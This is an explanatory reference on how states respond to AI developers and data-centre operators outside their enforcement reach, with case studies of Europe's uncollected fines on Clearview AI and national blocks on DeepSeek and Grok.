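# How states can respond to AI developers and compute operators outside their regulatory reach

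## What puts an AI developer or data-centre operator out of a state's reach

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly through national or regional law. The European Union has its AI Act, several American states have their own statutes, and data-protection authorities apply older privacy rules to firms that gather data for AI. The companies subject to these rules work across borders. A developer may train a model in one country, on chips in a second, and offer it to users in a hundred others. Compute refers to the processing power this takes and the specialised chips that provide it, and a compute operator is a firm or state body that owns or runs the data centres.

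A state's regulatory reach is the set of actors on whom it can enforce its rules in practice, which is usually smaller than the set its law claims to cover. A developer or operator is outside that reach if it works from a place where the state cannot collect a fine, seize a server or arrest a director. If such an actor breaks the state's rules, the state has to cut the actor off from something it wants, bargain with it, or do both.

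### Writing a rule and enforcing it

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to act. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) separates three kinds: legislative jurisdiction is the power to make rules, judicial jurisdiction is the power to decide whether someone has broken them and what should follow, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose the consequence by force, by taking away liberty or property. A state needs different ties to a person for each. To legislate for conduct abroad, it needs some link to that conduct, such as the involvement of its own nationals or harm felt at home. To send its officers abroad, it needs the consent of the state where they will act.

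In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the classic authority, the Permanent Court of International Justice found no general ban on a state extending its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad. It also held that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the freedom to legislate has since narrowed: states now give a legal basis when they regulate foreigners abroad, and other states object to exorbitant claims of jurisdiction. The bar on enforcement in foreign territory still holds.

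Legislators have made wide use of their remaining freedom to apply laws to companies based elsewhere. California's AI laws, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes them, cover any company that makes a system accessible to Californians, wherever it has its headquarters. The model for this approach is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and scholars differ on how much force it has abroad. Van Benthem and colleagues call it successful in protecting EU residents against any firm that processes their data, regardless of location. Azzi, in *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope of the General Data Protection Regulation*, asks whether it gives the EU "bark jurisdiction" or "bite jurisdiction", since many of the firms it covers have no physical presence in the EU. She answers that some direct tools exist, such as local representatives and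 cooperation between regulators, but that indirect pressure matters more, including damage to reputation, firms' own incentives to comply, and the rules on sending data out of the EU. Azzi's account is more useful for AI because it suggests that compliance will depend on whether a firm has European customers to lose. A firm with none has very little reason to comply, even though the same article of the regulation may cover it as covers firms that do.

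Making rules and enforcing them are less distinct than this suggests. Oxman notes that merely passing a statute can draw a diplomatic protest because it carries an implicit threat of enforcement. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines jurisdiction to enforce as a country's ability "to induce or compel compliance" or to punish noncompliance, and a state can induce compliance from within its own territory.

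Svantesson, a scholar of internet law, builds a theory on that possibility. The legal scholars Goldsmith and Wu observed that governments can control offshore internet activity only through local intermediaries, local assets and local persons, but Svantesson rejects the "only". A court can bar a foreign firm from trading in the country, declare debts owed to it unenforceable there, or forbid residents to deal with it. He calls these "market destroying measures". They take effect within the state's territory and are a form of territorial leverage, which is pressure through the market, networks, assets and people that a state controls at home. Compute leverage comes from control over the supply, servicing or permitted use of AI chips, wherever the chips are. States have very unequal amounts of both. The working paper *Jurisdiction Unbound* argues that in practice a few powerful countries have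 the capacity to set cross-border rules and carry them out, which makes "sovereign equals" a poor description of how jurisdiction works.

### Four ways to be out of reach

A developer or operator is most clearly out of a state's reach when it has no office or assets there. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, in countries where it has no office, but a regulator can collect such a fine only from property it can reach. The firm's home courts are unlikely to help, since, as Oxman observes, courts rarely apply the administrative, criminal or tax laws of other states. A firm can also relocate to avoid stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the problems that weak international coordination leaves open. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use, including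 customer identification, output filtering and off-switches. It finds seven that a domestic regulator could use as a main tool, but none of the seven reaches a foreign provider that does not sell into the territory.

A firm may have offices, customers and bank accounts in the regulating state and still be hard to act against because its home government protects it. American developers that can count on the US government's support against the EU's AI Act are in this position. The regulator has the legal power it needs, but using it may provoke tariffs or other retaliation against its own country. The government protecting the firm is also usually the one best placed to discipline it, because a state has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they are.

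Chips can be in one country and their users in another, as when Chinese firms rent US-made chips in third countries. The host country has the most obvious claim over a data centre on its soil, but the operator's home country may also have one. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often it does, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US-operated share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all the projects, which accounted for 5% of the total value.

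These figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They do show that a government can build a data centre at home in the name of sovereignty and still have it run by a company subject to American law. Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim over a data centre is not control of it. Whether the claim has any effect depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments.

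Finally, a developer can put a model out of a state's reach by publishing its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. People can still run copies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, for example, in countries that have blocked its app. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A site can make such a model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Users have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models, that is, trained them a little further, specifically to disable the developers' safeguards.

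*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once a model's weights are downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe their use. It adds that watermarks and fingerprints, which might trace a copy to its source, are harder to sustain in open models than in models that a company runs on its own computers. Courts can order a firm to destroy a model, but weights can be copied quickly and disguised by further training. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), such an order therefore depends on the firm's own sworn statement that it has obeyed.

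A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, even if it wants to. In the other three situations, the absent firm, shielded firm or foreign data centre can still change its behaviour under the right pressure. Ansari sees control of the hardware as the fallback when a model runs on a user's own machine, outside any commercial platform. That may work for models that need a data centre, but it looks much weaker for the small, efficient models that, as he also notes, now run on consumer hardware.

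### From isolation to engagement

A state's possible responses range from isolation to engagement. Isolation means denying an actor market access, supplies, finance or dealings because it does not comply. Engagement means continuing to deal with the actor, with or without conditions, to influence it. A government is close to isolation if it bars a chatbot from its market and forbids its residents to pay the developer, and close to engagement if it leaves the chatbot on sale while officials discuss its faults with the company.

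Conditional access lies in between. The state permits a product, a licence or a shipment of chips on stated terms and withdraws permission if the actor breaks them. The actor has no reason to comply if it expects to be excluded whatever it does, or to keep its access whatever it does. A ban that the state will lift once the developer meets published terms therefore belongs in the middle of the scale, although it looks the same as a permanent ban on the day it takes effect.

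### What the rule is for

A state's response can achieve one purpose and fail at another. The state may want to protect people inside its territory, for example from a service that mishandles their personal data. It may want the developer to change its conduct everywhere it has users. Or it may want to prevent anyone from getting a dangerous capability, such as practical help in making a biological weapon.

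Excluding a developer from a state's market can protect residents without the developer's cooperation, to the extent that the block holds. Svantesson counts it as a merit of market-destroying measures that they affect the offender's business in only one market and leave it free to trade elsewhere. But a state that wanted to change the developer's conduct has then failed, because the firm leaves and carries on as before in other countries. If the state instead engages with the developer and it agrees to a safeguard, it may apply that safeguard in every market, but residents stay exposed during the talks.

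Preventing a capability from existing anywhere is the hardest aim, because one developer's compliance does not bind others, and published weights remain available whatever their developer later promises. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects, but that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. If that is right, a state that blocks downloads may reduce casual use at home while the most determined users keep their copies. The argument favours controlling chips over controlling files, at least for models large enough to need many chips.

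### When cutting an actor off changes its conduct

For the aim of changing conduct, a short inequality sets out what has to be true. It is this reference's own simplification and not a result from the literature on sanctions. Let L be what the actor loses when a state cuts it off. Let s be the share of that loss that someone else makes good, either another supplier or a patron, meaning an outside state, or a firm acting with its backing, that supplies or protects what the actor cannot get elsewhere. Let c be the cost of complying. The actor's remaining loss is (1 − s)L, and isolation changes its conduct only if

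(1 − s)L > c.

If refusing a state's demand costs an actor L = 100, in any unit of money, and complying costs c = 30, the actor complies when it has no outside help. If a patron replaces a share s of the loss from refusing, the pressure fails once s reaches 1 − c/L, which is 0.7 here. At s = 0.5, refusing costs 50 and complying is still cheaper, but at s = 0.8 refusing costs only 20. A heavier demand or a smaller market lowers the threshold. With c at 60 and L at 100, it is 0.4. With c at 30 and L at 40, it is 0.25. If L is below c, as it ordinarily is when a small state faces a large developer, the pressure fails without a patron.

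The inequality does not account for pride. A company's founders, or a government behind them, may refuse an order that would be easy to obey because they do not want to be seen obeying it. One can add the humiliation to c, but nobody can measure it beforehand, and raising c after each refusal to fit the outcome does not explain the refusal.

It also assumes that the regulator knows s. *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing* examines target states that borrow abroad to withstand sanctions. Some get interest-free capital from a friendly "black knight" state, while others must pay market rates they may be unable to afford. The sanctioning state cannot tell which kind of target it faces, so a target without a patron has reason to pretend it has one. An AI developer could bluff in the same way. In the example above, an actor whose true s is 0.5 would give in, but if it persuades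 the regulator that s is 0.8, the regulator may drop a threat that would have worked.

*Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of course notes, quotes the political scientist Bryan Early, who wrote in 2011 that nearly every theory expects third parties to undercut sanctions but that the empirical support for this had been "surprisingly weak". Early responded by measuring third parties' activity better over time and asking whether politically motivated patrons are enough to make sanctions fail, or whether commercial suppliers matter too. The s in the inequality combines both kinds of help, although patrons may keep supplying when a fall in price might lead commercial suppliers to stop.

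Finally, the inequality includes only the target's losses. A state that bans a widely used model also deprives its own firms and citizens of it, and a state that withholds chips reduces its own chipmakers' sales. If the target's home government protects it, the state also faces retaliation. If the total harm to the state exceeds what compliance is worth to it, the target can reasonably doubt that the threat is serious, however large L is.

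## Fines on Clearview AI from states where it has no office

Clearview AI is an American company that sells face searches, and European regulators have fined it without being able to collect. Its software gathers photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a facial vector, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Judge Hamilton (2026), writing for a US court of appeals in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, explains that a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion.

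Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has pursued the company since 2021. Walmart and Bank of America once used the service. Clearview now sells to police forces and other government agencies.

According to the Czech news site Lupa.cz, the GDPR treats the vector computed from a photograph of a face as biometric data, but not the ordinary photograph itself. It forbids processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, and Clearview meets none of them. Regulators also objected that the company had not informed the people in its database, kept their data indefinitely, and refused requests to see or delete it. The French authority reasoned that people who post pictures online do not reasonably expect a company to use them to build a face-recognition system for police.

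### The fines and what Clearview has paid

Regulators in five European countries have fined the company. The amounts below come from Lupa.cz.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million, for not obeying the 2022 decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | just over €30 million |

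The four EU countries' fines total more than €95 million. Several of the authorities also ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data. Austria imposed no fine, but in May 2023 its regulator found a breach and ordered the company to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU (European Data Protection Board, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023).

As of November 2025, Clearview had not shown that it had paid any of the fines, according to statements from European regulators cited by Lupa.cz. Clearview never challenged the EU decisions in court, as noyb points out, so a pending appeal does not explain the non-payment in the EU.

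### Why the fines had no effect

Clearview has no branch, employees or bank account in the EU. Lupa.cz reports that no treaty between the EU and the United States requires them to recognize each other's data-protection penalties. Italy and Greece both tried and failed to deliver their decisions through consulates in New York.

The GDPR requires foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators and residents can contact. Clearview has not appointed one, and a regulator that cannot collect a fine for the scraping would have the same problem collecting a fine for this violation. The requirement helps with companies that are willing to cooperate but would otherwise be hard to contact.

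Clearview also has no European customers to lose, so the loss L that Europe can impose in the inequality (1 − s)L > c is close to zero. The company says the cost of complying, c, is very high, and Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports its argument that a British order to delete data could end its business. There is reason to doubt this. Clearview told a Canadian court that it could not keep residents of British Columbia out of its database, but the judge replied that it had already done something similar for Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. Still, the exact value of c hardly matters when L is so small, and Clearview can refuse to comply even without a patron to cover its losses.

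Clearview earns its income in places where European regulators have no influence. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, is building the company's system into its intelligence and targeting work.

A regulator can have a low collection rate even when the companies it fines are within its reach. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology firms with European headquarters in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and a company that appeals can delay that for years. But Google and Meta have offices, bank accounts and many customers in the EU, so Ireland can expect to collect whatever the courts uphold. Italy still cannot collect its fine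 on Clearview, even though no appeal or court confirmation is outstanding.

### The British case on foreign police clients

The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has fought a fine in court. The case concerns whether British law covers the company, and it has run for more than four years.

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered jurisdiction first. In October 2023, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025) recounts, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it regulates. The GDPR excludes processing in the course of "an activity which falls outside the scope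 of Union law", and Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioners Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025) identifies this exclusion as the basis for the ruling. Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement and security agencies, whose work the EU does not regulate, and the tribunal extended the exclusion to the company serving them.

The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges found that Clearview's processing relates to the monitoring of UK residents' behaviour, which brings a foreign company within the law. They also held that the exclusion does not cover a private company merely because its customers are states, so selling to foreign police does not exempt Clearview. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data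 protection* (2026) notes that the judges sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the lower tribunal.

Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and that its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. It also argues that even if its processing does relate to its clients' monitoring, that processing falls outside UK law because it is part of a service to foreign states.

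Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, answers that only governments can claim the protection that international law gives them. It points out that Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. It also argues that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, because it would then not matter who the clients are. Rijo had to reconstruct Clearview's position from Privacy International's written argument, so the description of that position comes from an opponent. News outlets had reported no judgment by early December 2026.

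Privacy International's argument about foreign clients seems stronger than Clearview's. If Clearview is right, a company could collect the faces of a country's whole population and escape that country's privacy law by selling only to police elsewhere. British Columbia's Court of Appeal objected to a similar result in February 2026, when it upheld an order against Clearview. It said that a company scraping the internet worldwide would otherwise be "immune from domestic privacy laws". BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) adds that the province's law can apply even to a company that has stopped doing business there.

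A victory for the ICO would establish only that the United Kingdom may regulate Clearview. The ICO would still have to defend the fine before the First-tier Tribunal and then collect it from a company in New York. The ruling would be more useful against a future company with British customers than against Clearview.

### Pursuing executives and users

Since the company has no assets in Europe, some regulators and campaigners have turned to the people who run it. The chair of the Dutch authority, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them for directing the violations. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, directors are liable if they know of the violations, have the authority to stop them, fail to do so and consciously accept the result. Clearview's managers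 can hardly say they did not know after so many published decisions. But the Dutch authority announced only an investigation, and a personal fine on someone living in New York is no easier to collect than a corporate one.

In October 2025 noyb turned to criminal law and filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets EU countries add criminal penalties to its administrative fines, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act, which carries up to a year in prison. Criminal procedure allows authorities to act across the EU, and Max Schrems, who leads noyb, said countries already run cross-border cases over stolen bicycles. If the prosecutors bring charges, an executive could face arrest on a visit to Europe.

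This would give Europe some territorial leverage that it now lacks, because executives may want to travel there even though the company does no business there. The threat is weak against someone willing to stay away, and it depends on prosecutors who may be reluctant to pursue the case. It may mainly affect people deciding whether to take a senior job at such a company or invest in one.

A state can also act against Clearview's users within its borders. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police used Clearview until 2020, when Canadian privacy regulators opened an investigation and the company withdrew from the country. American plaintiffs sued both Clearview and one of its customers, the department store Macy's. Penalties on domestic users are much easier to enforce than a fine on a foreign firm, since a police force or a shop cannot move abroad. They can keep a country's own agencies from searching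 the database, but not foreign agencies looking for that country's residents, which is the situation Europeans are in.

### The settlements in the United States

Clearview has had to take American courts more seriously, because its headquarters, staff and money are within their reach. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. In May 2022 the company settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought in Illinois. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois act, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Hamilton writes that its customers since then have been only federal and state agencies and their contractors. When other states, including California and Virginia,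 passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview extended the opt-out to them or stopped doing business there.

Money has been harder to obtain from Clearview, even in the United States. A larger class action covers everyone in the country whose biometric data is or was in the company's database. The retired judge who mediated it attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore settled for the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. The class would receive its share if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since final approval of the settlement.

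Two class members objected that paying them in equity tied their compensation to the growth of the business they wanted to stop. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement's approval because nobody had separately represented the class members who would receive the least. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. The court saw no inherent problem with paying in equity or with leaving the company's practices unchanged, and it sent the case back to the district court.

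The mediator's statement also suggests that Clearview could not have paid all of the European fines, which total more than €95 million. Even a regulator with full access to its assets would probably not have collected the full amount. Fines of that size would still have been a serious threat to a company with a European business to protect.

Lupa.cz credits the Illinois law with succeeding where the GDPR failed, because individuals can sue without waiting for a regulator and the law specifies the damages. This is persuasive, although Illinois plaintiffs also had the advantage of suing an American company in American courts. Lupa.cz also argues that the law has a national effect because technology firms cannot separate their systems by territory. That does not fit Clearview's opt-outs, which vary from state to state. New York, where the company is based, had none when the appeals court ruled.

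### What the fines achieved

The European authorities mainly wanted to protect their own residents, but have not done so. According to Lupa.cz, Clearview continues to operate as before, and a European may still be in the database when an American border officer searches it. Europeans have some protection at home because Clearview has no European police forces among its customers.

The fines have not changed the company's conduct elsewhere either. The changes Clearview did make, such as giving up private customers, followed lawsuits and legislation in the United States, and its opt-outs are available only to residents of certain US states.

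If the aim was to prevent anyone from having such a search engine, closing Clearview would not have been enough. A rival, PimEyes, sells searches of around 3 billion faces to the general public, with subscriptions from about €30 a month. Its founders came from Poland, and the company has since moved to the Seychelles and Belize, apparently to avoid both EU and American jurisdiction. An American court can at least get Clearview to negotiate, but PimEyes has no comparable home state with an evident interest in disciplining it.

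## National blocks on DeepSeek and Grok and the terms for lifting them

Unlike Clearview, which had no European customers for a regulator to cut off, DeepSeek and Grok have users in the countries that have acted against them. Those users mostly reach the chatbots through companies with local offices, such as Apple, Google and internet providers. A government can therefore interrupt the service without acting against the developer directly.

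DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose free chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is also available on his social network X. Italy, South Korea and the German state of Berlin objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data. The company changed its service for South Korea but refused what Italy and Berlin demanded.

### Italy's order of January 2025

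On 28 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's two operating companies for information about their service. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

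The Garante rejected this on 30 January. It found that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, since the website still worked there and registered users could still log in. It also found that the privacy policy existed only in English, that the company stored users' data in China without the required safeguards, and that it had no representative in the EU. The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and criminal penalties, and it opened an investigation.

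The Garante announced in *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante Privacy, 2025) that it had blocked DeepSeek, but it had given orders only to DeepSeek. The company had already withdrawn its app from the stores, and no internet provider had to cut off the website. The order also set no terms for lifting the block. DeepSeek could tell from the listed violations what it needed to fix, but the Garante did not promise that fixing them would be enough.

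The order seems to have had little effect on the website. In December 2025, more than ten months later, officials of another Italian authority were getting answers from the chatbot. The app's status is less clear. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, is probably wrong to claim that the service returned after DeepSeek made corrections and commitments on data protection. The competition authority still described the app as withdrawn from Italian stores in December 2025, and Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, on the Garante's annual report of July 2026, lists the order without mentioning that it was lifted.

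### South Korea's suspension and its terms

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters in late January 2025. DeepSeek did not deny that Korean law applied, and the commission said the company had acknowledged that its consideration of domestic privacy law was "somewhat lacking" (Fortune, 2025). New downloads stopped on 15 February.

Officials described the suspension as voluntary and, according to The Korea Times (2025), thought it was the first time DeepSeek had withdrawn by choice. However, DeepSeek had done much the same in Italy about two weeks earlier. A company under investigation may withdraw an app to avoid being ordered to, so the suspension may not have been entirely voluntary. People who already had the app or used the website could continue, but the commission advised them to be careful.

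The commission announced its findings in April. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, it found that DeepSeek had been sending whatever users typed to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek had also published no privacy policy in Korean and gave users no way to keep their prompts out of AI training. It claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but did not check users' ages.

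DeepSeek had corrected several of these faults during the inspection. It submitted a Korean privacy policy in March, let users opt out of training and introduced age checks. It also stopped sending new prompts to Volcano, on 10 March according to Asia Business Daily but on 10 April according to CADE's *Privacy violations*.

For clear violations, the commission then issued "correction recommendations" that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts already at Volcano and publish its policy in Korean. Where the law was less clear, it issued "improvement recommendations", which included better security and a representative in South Korea. A company that accepts correction recommendations within ten days is treated as having received a formal order, and Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) adds that the company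 must report on its progress within 60 days. The commission planned at least two checks of its own and left DeepSeek to decide when to resume downloads.

The app was back in both stores by 28 April, five days after the commission's decision. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, the new privacy policy had a separate section for South Korea. It named four foreign recipients of users' data, three in China and one in the United States. It also told users that they could refuse the transfer, but the data of those who do not refuse can still go to China.

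Downloads resumed before the commission had verified that the prompts at Volcano were deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the commission issued a finding during the final review of a competition for good administrative practice. That is weak evidence that DeepSeek deleted the prompts. Any user can see the changes to the privacy policy and the opt-out, so those are easier to confirm.

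### Italy's consumer case

DeepSeek eventually negotiated with an Italian regulator. In April 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that AI models sometimes produce. DeepSeek's only warning was a short notice in English that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only". The AGCM thought this was too little information for Italian users.

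DeepSeek, which had earlier told the Garante it was not in the Italian market, asked to see the case file, attended a hearing and offered commitments, which it revised twice. AGCM (2025) made the commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reported the closure on 5 January.

DeepSeek promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page, with another inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian and show them by default to anyone with an Italian IP address. The AGCM said this was the first time the site had been adapted for a particular country. DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the models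 further and giving them access to current sources. That promise is much harder to check, because the decision sets no target.

The company had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 days to report back. In April 2026 AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirmed that the permanent warnings were in place. By then the authority had closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service Nova AI, also in return for commitments. DeepSeek agreed to much the same warnings as Mistral, even though Mistral, unlike DeepSeek, has its headquarters in the EU, where regulators can collect a fine.

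The AGCM can fine a company between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking its commitments, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly. These threats probably do not explain why DeepSeek agreed, because it has no office outside China.

The consumer settlement that DeepSeek negotiated with the AGCM is hard to reconcile with the Garante's order. DeepSeek cannot show Italian terms to a person with an Italian IP address without processing that person's data, which the Garante has told it to stop doing. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, also claimed authority over DeepSeek. It argued that DeepSeek works as a search engine and so falls under the EU's rules for online platforms, but the AGCM replied that web search is an optional feature. When several regulators act separately, a foreign company can satisfy the one whose demands are easiest to meet and ignore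 the others.

### Working through app stores, internet providers and search engines

App stores, internet providers and search engines can each restrict access to a service in a different way. An app store can remove an app in one country, which stops new installations but usually leaves existing copies working. An internet provider can refuse to connect its customers to a service's addresses. That can disable both the website and installed apps, but customers can get around it with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. A search engine can remove links to a service, but people who know the address can still go to it directly.

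The withdrawals in Italy and South Korea affected only the app stores, so DeepSeek's website stayed open in both countries. It is hard to tell how much the withdrawals reduced use. ECC-Net Italia reports that the AGCM asked DeepSeek how many Italians used its models, but the AGCM's decision does not give a number.

Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to have the app removed without DeepSeek's cooperation. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to withdraw the app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal requirements for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek, in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, reports that Berlin decided against a fine because it could not enforce one in China.

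On 27 June Kamp instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms to review such reports and decide what to do. Her legal objection rested on the GDPR, which allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the EU has judged the destination's protection adequate or the company provides equivalent safeguards. The EU has made no such judgment about China, and DeepSeek had not convinced Kamp that Germans' data was safe there from the Chinese authorities, who have extensive rights to access data (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

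Apple and Google both refused to remove the DeepSeek app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The commissioner's office planned to complain to the two companies under Article 20 of the DSA. If that failed, it could take the matter to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21, which cannot impose a binding decision. Both companies have Irish subsidiaries that European authorities can fine, but the commissioner's office does not enforce the DSA in Germany, and an Article 16 notice is not an order to remove an app.

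The platforms' refusal is understandable. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices make Apple and Google "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another because of a non-binding notice. To agree with Berlin, Apple would have had to assess how Chinese law protects data. A binding court decision would remove much of this objection, because the stores would be carrying out the court's judgment.

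### Grok and the EU ban on nudification systems

Early in 2026, Grok caused an international scandal by generating intimate images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia responded by blocking it.

A national block protects people less well from sexualised images made with Grok than from DeepSeek's data transfers. Someone who stops using DeepSeek stops sending it prompts, but the victim of a sexualised image may never have used Grok. If Indonesia blocks Grok, a user in another country can still make an image of an Indonesian and post it online. Europeans have the same problem with Clearview. To protect its residents fully, a government needs xAI to change what Grok generates in every country.

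A government may have more leverage over Musk's companies than over DeepSeek, because it can also threaten to block X, which sells advertising. A government may lift a block because the safeguards are effective or because the block has become unpopular, so restored access alone does not show that the block worked. To find out, someone other than the company has to test whether the chatbot still produces the images that prompted the block.

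The EU changed its law in response to the outcry over Grok, according to Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned "nudification" systems, which create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell such a system in the EU, put it into service or use it for these purposes (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Companies that offer more general image tools must build in safeguards against this use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

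National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that individuals can also go directly to court, as they can in Illinois, though a plaintiff who wins may be unable to collect from an app maker with no assets in Europe.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission therefore also used the DSA to question intermediaries. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services, and what they had done to prevent it. According to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), the Commission chose them because app stores are often the main way people find these apps, and search engines are another.

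The Commission had already asked the two app stores about nudification apps in October 2025, according to Hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025). It asked again fourteen months later, so the earlier questions evidently had not settled the matter. The new requests can lead to an investigation and fines, but they are not a finding that any of the companies broke the law.

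This gives the Commission a stronger position than Berlin had. It can penalise the platforms itself, and the ban makes it easier for them to judge whether an app is illegal. A store can tell from the listing that an app advertising the ability to undress people in photographs is illegal. A general chatbot such as Grok is harder to judge, because its listing does not show whether its safeguards work.

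### What remains available after a block

If the app stores removed the app, a German company could still run one of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, or pay a European data centre to do so, because DeepSeek publishes the weights.

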